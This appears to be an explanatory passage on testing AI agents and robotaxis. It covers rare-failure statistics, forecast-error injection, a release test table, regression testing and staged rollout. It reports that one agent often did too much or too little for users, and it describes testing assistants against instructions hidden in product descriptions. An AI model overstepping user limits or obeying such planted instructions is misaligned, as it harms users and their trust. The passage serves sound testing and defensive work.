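Test results also depend on who judges the agent. Oh and colleagues had AI models rate how far a user would trust each agent, and the ratings mostly followed the quality of the work. Claude Opus 5 got 4.6 out of 5 for technical competence, although it did either too much or too little for the user in nearly half of cases. The 30 people in the study were much less forgiving. On a five-point scale, their trust fell by 1.86 points on average when an agent stopped respecting the user's limits, and rose by only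 1.27 when an agent began respecting them again. A developer who relies on AI judges could therefore release an assistant that its users soon stop trusting.

### How many trials a rare failure takes

If a failure happens with probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester can be 95% confident that failures are rarer than p once that chance falls to 5%, which takes about 3/p trials without a failure. Cruise reported one crash of its kind in 123,560 left turns. Showing that a new version fails less often than that would take about 370,000 left turns without such a crash. A hundred cars each making 20 left turns a day would need about six months, and a single failure would raise the requirement to about 590,000 turns.

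Simulation is faster than road testing, but running one scene 370,000 times covers less variety than driving through 370,000 different junctions. A software update can also make earlier evidence out of date, as Waymo's did in August 2025.

Testing a self-driving car's forecasts separately from its recovery from bad ones can reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose the car badly misjudges another driver in fewer than one turn in 1,000, and crashes in fewer than one in 124 of those cases. Crashes that follow a misjudgment then happen in fewer than one turn in 124,000. Showing that the misjudgment rate is this low takes about 3,000 turns without a bad forecast. Showing the same for the crash rate after a misjudgment takes about 370 tests in which the tester deliberately makes the forecast wrong and the car still avoids a crash. Each result has 95% confidence, so the two together have at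 least 90%.

Testing a car with artificial forecast errors works as a shortcut only if those errors resemble real ones. Real errors probably cluster in crowded or unusual scenes, where the car also has less room to recover, so the tester should put the wrong forecasts into those scenes.

### A possible release test

A release test should cover each use that the agent makes of its forecasts.

| Use | What the tester does | What the agent must do |
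|---|---|---|
| Yield | Has people walk up to the kerb and stop, or pretend to cross | Slow smoothly, then move on when it is safe |
| Proceed | Gives the planner a confident but wrong forecast | Avoid a collision anyway |
| Help | Includes moments when the user needs nothing | Do nothing |
| Ask | Has the person asked give a wrong answer | Check for other evidence before taking a risk |
| Override | Sets a clear signal or order against a confident forecast | Follow the signal or order |

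For the Las Vegas crash, the tester would set the predicted chance that the car pulls out to 99%, then have the car stop. Repeating this at different speeds and distances would show when the robotaxi can no longer recover. Such tests might reveal large effects. The household robot in *HINT-Plan* (2026), which delivers and returns items, succeeded 97.9% of the time when it had inferred the person's intention correctly and 20.6% when it hadn't. Wrong forecasts may not explain the whole gap, because situations where intentions are hard to read may also be harder in other ways. The researchers also ran the robot with the person's true goal supplied, and a tester could measure the harm from a wrong forecast directly by supplying a false goal instead.

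Tests with feigned intentions should include people who want to make the agent less careful, as well as people who want to delay it. A driver might signal a turn to an autonomous car and then go straight on, or someone might hide instructions to an assistant in a product description. Some delay is acceptable when someone is bluffing, but the car should keep enough room to stop, and the assistant should make the same recommendation it would have made without the instructions.

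Tests in which a signal conflicts with a forecast are easier to score, because the right answer doesn't depend on a probability. A car has to wait for a school bus with flashing lights, whatever it forecasts. The tester should also hide the lights for a moment, as a passing truck would, and check that the car still waits.

After every update, developers should rerun all of these tests as regression tests on the whole system, not just the predictor. It helps to run the old and new versions side by side and examine every scene where they behave differently. If the old version waited for the bus in all of 1,000 scenes and the new one drove past in 12, an average driving score might barely change, but the comparison would identify those 12 scenes. The comparison covers only situations in the test collection, so every crash, complaint and near miss should be added as a new scene.

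Staged release can reveal some problems that the tests miss. The company starts with a few cars, preferably with safety drivers, and expands only after enough of the relevant encounters. For example, if the cars encounter 3,000 stopped school buses without a violation, the company can be 95% confident that they illegally pass fewer than one in 1,000. A million miles driven during the summer holidays would provide almost no evidence about this. The company should also decide beforehand what would halt the expansion, such as one confirmed violation, because it will be under pressure to explain the first one away. For an assistant, the stages can limit what it may do as well as how many people have it. It could start by preparing drafts, then take actions that the user can undo, and spend money or send messages only after doing both well.
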